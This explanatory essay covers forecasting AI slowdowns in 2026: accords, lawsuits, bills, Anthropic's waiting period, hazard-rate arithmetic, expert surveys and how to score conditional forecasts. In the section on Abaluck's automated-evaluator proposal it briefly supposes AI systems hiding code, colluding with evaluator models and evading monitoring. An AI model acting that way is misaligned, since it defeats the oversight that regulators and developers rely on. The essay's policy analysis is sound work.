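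On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that mostly confirmed the existing regime of self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen.

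The lawsuits put conflicting pressures on developers. Nonprofits have sued five developers, seeking a halt to frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026), and California has sued OpenAI over the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). But chatbot subscribers have also sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

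Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

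### How much Anthropic's rules slow it down

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced two measures, which Parekh (2026) summarises in his newsletter *AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed legislating a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

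The six-week delay sounds like the larger sacrifice, but it probably matters less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
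| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The model estimates that the pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. It is plausible that this delay matters less than a waiting period, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it and can use what they learn when the training run starts, whereas a waiting period delays their use of each new, better model for research. The figures for the longer wait are on the high side, since they assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures also depend on a forecasting model that had badly underestimated AI's contribution to research only weeks earlier.

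### Why the hazard changes

A constant hazard rate describes these events poorly because incidents can raise the rate. The workshop's forecasts give an idea of how much. A 10 percent chance of compute limits over about 20 months is a hazard of 0.5 percent a month. If a catastrophe came halfway through, the hazard would have to rise to about 3 percent a month afterwards for the total chance to reach 30 percent.

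A 3 percent monthly chance of federal limits implies a 13 percent chance of limits within the nearly five months after the break-in, and a 0.5 percent monthly chance implies 2 percent. Limits were unlikely at either rate, so their absence in December is very weak evidence against the idea that incidents lead to policy.

Public attention also fades. Suppose the chance of a restriction is 3 percent a month for six months after each serious incident and 0.5 percent a month otherwise. Over two years, the total chance is then 11 percent with no incident, 24 percent with one and 35 percent with two that are at least six months apart. A forecaster using these rates has to forecast incidents too. More capable models can probably do more damage when they misbehave, so restrictions are more likely in futures where AI advances fastest.

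Elections change the hazard of a law passing at known times. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin around December 2028, a year or more after the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. Forecasters should therefore estimate the hazard of a law passing separately from the hazard of it taking effect.

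An executive order can take effect much faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the government could make companies slow down with almost no preparation. The simplest of their four options is a temporary pause, enforced for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. The others are to require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to published safety research, to ban the use of recent models for AI research, and to set a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors.

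### Forecasts that trigger a pause

Forecasts can change the probability of a slowdown. Amodei justified his call for one partly by forecasting that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving forecasts this influence by law.

Under the proposal, several AI models serving as evaluators have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator regularly forecasts the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if current plans continue. When the probability crosses a threshold, the developer must pause. It can resume once the forecast risk of doing so has stayed low for a fixed period.

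The forecasts have to be conditional on development continuing as planned. Suppose a forecast above 10 percent triggers a pause, and the chance of a disaster is 12 percent without a pause and 1 percent with one. An unconditional forecast of 12 percent would trigger the pause and so be far too high, while one of 1 percent would not trigger it and so be far too low. No unconditional forecast is correct here once people have reacted to it, but a forecast of 12 percent if development continues is correct whether or not there is a pause.

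However, nobody can score that forecast if the pause happens, so the evaluators' track record would include only forecasts that were too low to trigger one. Abaluck suggests testing the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. Good results on these would be reassuring, but they would not show that the evaluators can judge disasters that have never happened.

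In Abaluck's comparison, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. Abaluck therefore proposes adding human forecasts until the models catch up. Developers might also hide information, and AI systems might hide code or collude with the evaluators. Abaluck would use evaluators from several sources, keep their identities secret from the developers and punish concealment, but accepts that these measures are unlikely to prevent all evasion by models.

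The rule for combining risks would strongly affect how often pauses occur. One option in the proposal is to use the highest of the tracked risks. If five risks are tracked, and random error pushes each forecast over the threshold in 2 percent of months, a false alarm occurs in nearly 10 percent of months. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 70 percent. Anyone forecasting a slowdown under such a law would need to forecast the evaluators' errors as well as the danger.

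There is no agreed threshold. Abaluck considers a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year a clear case for immediate action. Lifland and colleagues give 1 percent a month as an example of a limit, which is about as strict because it compounds to 11 percent a year.

### Whether a slowdown is likely

Several developments make a slowdown more likely than it was a year ago. The leaders of three frontier companies have publicly asked for one, and many of their employees want the government to be able to impose it. Both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP forecasting panel agreed that faster progress makes AI riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Trump's dismissal of these fears is weaker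 evidence against a slowdown than it appears, because his administration had shut off two Anthropic models in June.

Rivalry with China is the strongest reason to doubt that a slowdown will happen. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments ruled out halting AI (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

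Rivalry with China may do more to shorten a slowdown than to prevent one. If Chinese models are some months behind, the US can slow down for a few months without losing its lead. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. But Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead is not that long. A slowdown that long would almost certainly require China's agreement.

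Investors are another obstacle to slowing AI, because the leading companies' valuations are hard to justify if progress stops. According to Basu, Anthropic's IPO prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Yet Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period. Investors apparently did not expect a 14-day wait to cost the company much, which fits the small delays in Lifland's estimates.

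Companies have good reasons to act before governments do, since they learn of problems first and can stop a training run without legislation. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken similar steps. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and proposed at least 60 for everyone. Slowing down together is legally risky, as the subscribers' suit shows, and Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver.

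Voluntary action can also raise or lower the chance of a law. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the White House accord as companies taking responsibility, which suggests he saw little need for more. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The evaluators now working inside companies could make a later law easier to enforce. State laws provide another route, unless Congress blocks them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

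On this evidence, more short slowdowns by individual companies are very likely. A binding federal limit on training in 2027 is unlikely without another serious incident, and a slowdown lasting years is even less likely.

Most of the published odds are for events other than limits on training or computing capacity. LEAP's 25 percent and Manifold's 40 percent, both given earlier, are for restrictions on model releases or access, so a cap on training alone wouldn't count toward either. The workshop's 15 percent does concern computing capacity, but it is more than three years old.

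### A ten-year slowdown in AI 2040

Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*, describes a much longer slowdown. The US and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have automated AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can monitor it and enforce limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and the countries enter a state the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

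Plan A is a conditional forecast. The project predicts what would happen if the deal were made, but considers a deal in this form unlikely. It wrote Plan A partly to test the policy, because it believes most AI proposals turn out not to work when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

Such a deal can also fail after it begins. The project treats secret AI programmes and the deal's decline as separate problems, each with its own supplement to the scenario. The table shows the probability that the deal would last the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 at different constant hazard rates.

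| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting until 2040 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 9% |

The treaty has better than even odds of lasting only if its annual chance of collapse stays below about 6 percent. By comparison, the chance of a change to American chip controls has been about 10 percent a month. A treaty should be more stable than export rules that one government can rewrite alone, but this one would have to survive at least two American presidential elections and rising pressure to defect as AI improved.

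A collapse could also undo much of the delay. If countries kept building data centres during the deal, developers would have far more computing power when it ended than in 2029, and could make the remaining progress faster than they would have then.

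## Combining the pieces: a worked forecast

The example below combines a capability trend with the chance that a policy change slows it. All the inputs are illustrative, though some are close to published estimates. Readers who disagree with an input can replace it and repeat the arithmetic.

The milestone is a time horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. That is 32 times the current 27 hours, or five more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the milestone in 1.5 years, around the middle of 2028.

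### A lasting slowdown

Suppose a lasting slowdown would cut the pace of progress to a quarter, so that each doubling took 14.4 months. Let the hazard rate of such a switch be 0.2 a year. The LEAP experts' answers about restrictions on model releases implied a similar rate, though a limit on training is a different event. The chance of no switch before the milestone is:

exp(−0.2 × 1.5) = exp(−0.3) = 0.74

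If a slowdown does start, after s years, then work that would have taken another 1.5 − s years takes four times as long. The milestone arrives after:

s + 4 × (1.5 − s) = 6 − 3s years

A slowdown that starts immediately delays the milestone to six years from now, and one that starts after a year delays it to three years from now.

The latest 10 percent of arrivals come from the earliest slowdowns, so the 90th percentile depends on the time s by which a slowdown has a 10 percent chance of having started. Solving 1 − exp(−0.2s) = 0.1 gives s = 0.53 years, which puts the 90th percentile at 6 − 3 × 0.53, or about 4.4 years.

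The median stays at 1.5 years because in most futures no slowdown happens before the milestone. It moves only when the probability of no slowdown, exp(−1.5 × hazard), falls below one half, which happens once the hazard passes ln 2 / 1.5, or about 0.46 a year. The 90th percentile starts to move at a hazard of only 0.07 a year.

| Hazard per year | Chance of no switch before the milestone | Median, years | 90th percentile, years |
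|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 41% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Two forecasters could publish the same median while one thinks a slowdown is nearly impossible and the other gives it a 45 percent chance.

The pace after the switch matters as much as the hazard. If progress continued at half the present pace, the 90th percentile would be 2.5 years. If it stopped for good, there would be no 90th percentile, because AI would never reach the milestone in 26 percent of futures.

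In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. For progress to slow to a quarter of its pace under this model, a developer whose computing power now triples every year would have to slow to growth of about 32 percent a year. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. In their model, algorithmic progress also takes some months to adjust to slower growth in computing power, so the example's sudden drop to a quarter of the pace exaggerates the early effect of a rule that slows progress by limiting chips.

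### Adding three complications

The trend is uncertain even without a policy change. Suppose the time to the milestone at an unrestricted pace has a median of 1.5 years, with a 10 percent chance of being under nine months and a 10 percent chance of being over three years. The three-year figure corresponds to a doubling time of 7.2 months, close to METR's older trend. A lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the time, fits these numbers. Combining it with the constant hazard and the lasting slowdown raises the median to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile to 6.1 years, and gives a 58 percent chance of reaching the milestone within two years.

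The hazard may also rise as AI becomes more capable, for instance because incidents become more serious. Suppose it is 0.1 a year for the first six months, 0.2 for the next six and 0.3 for the last six. The total chance of a slowdown before the milestone is still 26 percent, but slowdowns tend to start later, when less work remains. With a fixed trend, the 90th percentile falls from 4.4 years to 3.7.

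If the hazard of a slowdown depends on capability, the timing of policy also depends on the capability trend. With a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, AI has an 82 percent chance of reaching the milestone without a slowdown if it needs one year, but only a 55 percent chance if it needs three. If each doubling instead carries a fixed risk, however long it takes, the chance is the same in both cases, because faster progress gives governments less time to act but also prompts them to act sooner.

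Finally, slowdowns can end. A year at a quarter of the pace delays the milestone by nine months. With a fixed trend, the 90th percentile would be 2.25 years if every slowdown lasted exactly one year, and 3.75 years if every slowdown lasted three. These figures ignore the small chance of a second slowdown before the milestone.

| Version | Median, years | 90th percentile, years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend, no slowdown | 1.5 | 1.5 |
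| Fixed trend, lasting slowdown | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| The same, with a rising hazard | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Fixed trend, three-year slowdown, constant hazard | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Uncertain trend, no slowdown | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Uncertain trend, lasting slowdown, constant hazard | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Uncertain trend, three-year slowdown, hazard rising with capability | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The last two rows require numerical integration. They differ by only a few weeks at the median but by two years at the 90th percentile, so a forecaster who cares about late arrivals should put more effort into estimating how long a slowdown would last than into refining the median.

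The hazard is itself a guess. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 a year, which averages 0.2. Over 1.5 years, the chance of no switch is 76 percent, close to the 74 percent that a fixed hazard of 0.2 gives. Over ten years, the chance is 32 percent instead of 14, because a regime that survives that long probably had the low hazard all along. Averaging the results over several hazards is therefore better for long forecasts than using the average hazard.

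### Whether people can use the model

Deployment needs a different calculation, because a government can withdraw a model and later allow it again. Suppose restrictions on public access start at a rate of a per year when none is in force, and last d years on average. An average cycle then consists of 1/a years without a restriction and d years with one. The long-run share of time under restriction is:

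d / (1/a + d) = ad / (1 + ad)

If suspensions like the one in June 2026 start about once a year and last 18 days, *ad* is 0.049 and the share is about 5 percent. If three-year restrictions start at a rate of 0.2 a year, *ad* is 0.6 and the share is 37.5 percent.

| | 18-day suspensions, rate 1 a year | Three-year restrictions, rate 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one starts within a year | 63% | 18% |
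| Long-run share of time restricted | 5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that one is in force two years from now | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that AI has reached the milestone by then and the public has access | 55% | 44% |

The two-year figures assume that access is open today and that a restriction is equally likely to end at any time. The 18-day suspensions would look worse if judged by the first row alone.

The last row multiplies the 58 percent chance of reaching the milestone within two years by the chance that access is open. That assumes the two are independent, which is too optimistic, because governments are more likely to restrict a model that can do five months of work. If restrictions were in force in 40 percent of the futures where AI had reached the milestone, the chance of public access to such a model would be 58 percent × 0.6, or 35 percent.

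Organisations may not use a model even when they are allowed to buy it, so a full forecast of deployment must also estimate how quickly they adopt it.

### Asking experts for the inputs

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. It is a useful model for forecasting AI policy because respondents separately estimated the probability of each scenario, the outcome in each scenario and the outcome overall.

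The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, and people in general at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios concerned capability and that regulation could still delay deployment.

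| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| US growth a year to 2030, median | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The survey closed before most of the progress of 2026, so its design is more useful now than its probabilities. Economists most often attributed the modest growth figures to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

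Karger and colleagues also measured where experts disagree. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance came from each person's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario was likely. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, and much less about how fast it will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in an earlier analysis.

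The result arises partly because the economists expect growth to differ little between scenarios. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the growth forecast by only 0.2 × 1.3, or 0.26 points. Some economists may also have pictured different levels of AI within the same scenario, which would count as disagreement about its effects, but the researchers think this had limited influence. Forecasts of time horizons would differ much more between regimes with and without a cap on training, so disagreement about the politics could matter far more.

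A survey for the worked forecast could ask these questions:

| Input | Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | When will AI reach the milestone if no new limit takes effect? | 0.75, 1.5 and 3 years (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) |
| Switch | What is the chance that a binding limit takes effect within one, two and four years? | 18%, 33% and 55% |
| Pace | How fast would time horizons grow under the limit? | A quarter of the present pace |
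| Duration | How long would the limit last? | Three years, or for good |
| Overall | When will AI reach the milestone, all things considered? | Compare with the mixture |

The switch question should define the limit precisely and allow for restrictions that nobody has thought of, so that the listed regimes cover every possibility. Asking about several dates, as the LEAP survey did for release restrictions, shows whether an expert expects the hazard to rise.

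For their main results, Karger and colleagues combined experts' forecasts by taking the median answer for each percentile, because this tends to be more accurate than pooling everyone's distributions. But when policy can change abruptly, the median can hide a minority view. If 40 percent of experts were certain of a permanent halt and the rest were certain there would be none, the median forecast would contain no halt. It is safer to combine the experts' probabilities for each policy regime first, then their forecasts within each regime.

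### Checking that the parts agree

The economists' scenario forecasts should average to something close to their overall forecast, and they do:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent

The overall median was 2.5. This is only a rough check, because the mixture identity applies to probabilities and averages, and these growth figures are medians. In the simplest version of the milestone forecast, the median is 1.5 years without a slowdown and 3.9 years with one. Weighting these by 74 and 26 percent gives 2.1 years, which is close to the average arrival time but well above the true median of 1.5 years.

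Probabilities allow an exact check. Take the version with an uncertain trend, a constant hazard and a lasting slowdown. It gives a 70 percent chance of reaching the milestone within two years if no slowdown starts in that time and a 34 percent chance if one does. The chance that one starts is 33 percent, so the overall forecast has to be:

0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.34 = 0.58

Suppose the forecaster instead announces 68 percent. Someone who could bet at all of these odds would be sure to make money. They could sell, for 68 cents, a claim that pays $1 if AI reaches the milestone. They would then buy two conditional versions of it, one for 70 cents that is refunded if a slowdown starts and one for 34 cents that is refunded if none does. They would also buy, for 24 cents, a claim that pays 36 cents if no slowdown starts. They gain about ten cents whatever happens, which is the gap between 68 and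 58 percent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. Among the language models tested, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not make them more accurate. A forecaster who finds an inconsistency should rethink the forecast, because rescaling the numbers doesn't fix what caused it.

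The spreads within the scenarios must also be consistent with the overall spread. The overall variance equals the weighted average of the variances within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenario averages. If a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 30 percent chance and puts the standard deviation of growth in it at three points, that scenario alone contributes 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, to the overall variance, so the overall standard deviation must be at least 1.6 points. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 percent of the economists' forecasts failed a test of this kind, although the curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to the answers may have caused some of the failures.

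### After a policy announcement

A policy announcement should first change the switch probability, because it provides little direct evidence of how fast AI improves under present rules. Suppose a government announces a cap on training that will take effect in six months, and the chance of a slowdown starting within a year was 18 percent before the announcement. If such announcements precede 60 percent of slowdowns but also occur in 10 percent of years without one, Bayes's rule raises the chance to 57 percent.

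With a fixed trend, a slowdown starting on the announced date would delay the milestone to 4.5 years from now. If we ignore every other risk, the median moves from 1.5 years to 4.5 because the chance of a slowdown has passed one half. The median would not have moved if that chance had risen only to 45 percent. A reader who follows only the median would see a three-year delay in one case and no change in the other, though the evidence differs only moderately.

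The forecaster should change the trend only if the announcement reveals something about AI itself. For example, a government that has just tested an alarming unreleased model may be restricting training because progress is faster than outsiders realise. In that case, the forecaster should make the unrestricted trend steeper and raise the probability of a slowdown.

Once the cap is in force, the forecaster is still uncertain about how severe it will be and how long it will last. As with tariffs, the longer the cap stays in place, the more likely it is to be long-lasting. Steady progress in the first few months is little evidence of whether the cap works. If later results keep missing the forecast in the same direction, the forecaster can apply a partial intercept correction.

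Conditional forecasts may need less frequent revision than the scenario weights. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. Its experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the original respondents had, but made similar growth forecasts. The two samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports keeping the parts of a forecast separate and updating each when relevant news arrives.

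### What to publish

The worked forecast fits in four numbers:

| Forecast for December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone, if no slowdown starts by then | 70% |
| AI reaches the milestone, if a slowdown starts by then | 34% |
| A slowdown starts by then | 33% |
| AI reaches the milestone, overall | 58% |

A reader who thinks a slowdown has a 60 percent chance can recalculate the overall forecast as 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.34, or 48 percent. This calculation requires the forecasts with and without a slowdown, so the 58 percent alone is not enough. Readers who see only the 70 percent may mistake it for the overall forecast, although it assumes no slowdown.

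The second number averages over slowdowns that start at any time in the two years, including some that start after AI has reached the milestone. If the slowdown started tomorrow, the chance would be only 2 percent. A forecaster whose readers are considering a particular policy should therefore publish a separate figure for a stated starting date.

Publishing the overall forecast also makes mistakes easier to find. Central banks often condition their forecasts on an interest rate path they do not expect, such as an unchanged rate. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, show that testing such forecasts requires strong assumptions about how far the assumed path was from what the bank expected and how much the difference mattered. They found some evidence that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had used information inefficiently, but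 the tests were weak. The published version (2008) argues that errors may go undetected longer than if central banks reported unconditional forecasts.

### Scoring each part

In December 2028, the forecaster can score the switch probability, the overall forecast and the conditional forecast whose condition was met. The table gives the Brier scores for each possible result, and lower scores are better.

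| Result | Conditional forecast | Switch probability | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, milestone reached | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| No slowdown, milestone not reached | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Slowdown, milestone reached | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Slowdown, milestone not reached | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

In the last row, the overall forecast scored poorly because the forecaster underestimated the chance of a slowdown. The forecast of the slowdown's effect was good, so the forecaster has no reason to change it. In the third row, the overall score is good only because two errors cancelled out, as in the Brexit example. One result proves little, so these scores become informative only over many questions.

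Two years is too long to wait for the first score, so forecasters can score intermediate forecasts much sooner, measuring the error in doublings. The same inputs imply a time horizon of about 270 hours in December 2027 at the present pace, but 48 hours if the slowdown starts immediately.

A condition may also hold only approximately. Suppose a forecast of 18 months assumed no slowdown, but companies then worked at a quarter of their usual pace for three months. They lost 2.25 months of progress, so the actual time should be compared with 20.25 months. This adjustment follows the logic of Faust and Wright's test and has the same weakness, because the estimated effect of the slowdown may be wrong. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, note that there had been little work on evaluating conditional forecasts, even though many institutions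 publish them.

Scoring becomes harder still when the forecast influences the policy, as in Abaluck's proposal for automatic pauses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. But a forecast that AI will soon reach a milestone might also attract investors who speed up the work, and then conditioning on policy alone is not enough.

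They also show that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward dishonesty. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident is 50 percent without a limit on training and 5 percent with one. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 without the limit and about 0.05, which is better, with it. The forecaster might frighten a minister into imposing a limit by claiming that the chance without one is 95 percent. That false claim would then never be scored, and the forecaster could expect the better score. One remedy in the paper combines a proper score with a reward for the outcomes that the decision-maker wants. A simpler precaution is to rely on many forecasters, none of whom has much influence alone.

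### When to leave the probabilities out

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts mainly to choose scenarios worth preparing for. They point out that defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also argue that plans for difficult scenarios often help in easier ones, and that planners tend to concentrate on futures that are comfortable and seem likely.

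This is good advice when a disaster would be severe, preparation costs little, and there is very little evidence about the probability. But budgets are limited, so somebody who prepares for one scenario and ignores another has judged, at least implicitly, how likely each one is.

Calculating a break-even probability can settle some of these decisions without a precise forecast. Suppose a hospital relies on one AI model and could keep a second one tested and ready for $200,000 a year. If a suspension of the first model would cost it $2 million, the backup pays for itself when the annual chance of a suspension is above 10 percent. If the hospital's advisers give estimates from 15 to 60 percent, it can buy the backup without resolving their disagreement. If their estimates run from 2 to 20 percent, it needs a better forecast of the chance of a suspension.

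Scenarios without probabilities are also better for finding out what would go wrong. A regulator preparing for a halt in training can ask who would verify it, what companies would do with idle chips and how it would end. The answers don't depend on whether the chance of a halt is 5 or 30 percent, and they may show that no government could carry out the halt in the forecast.
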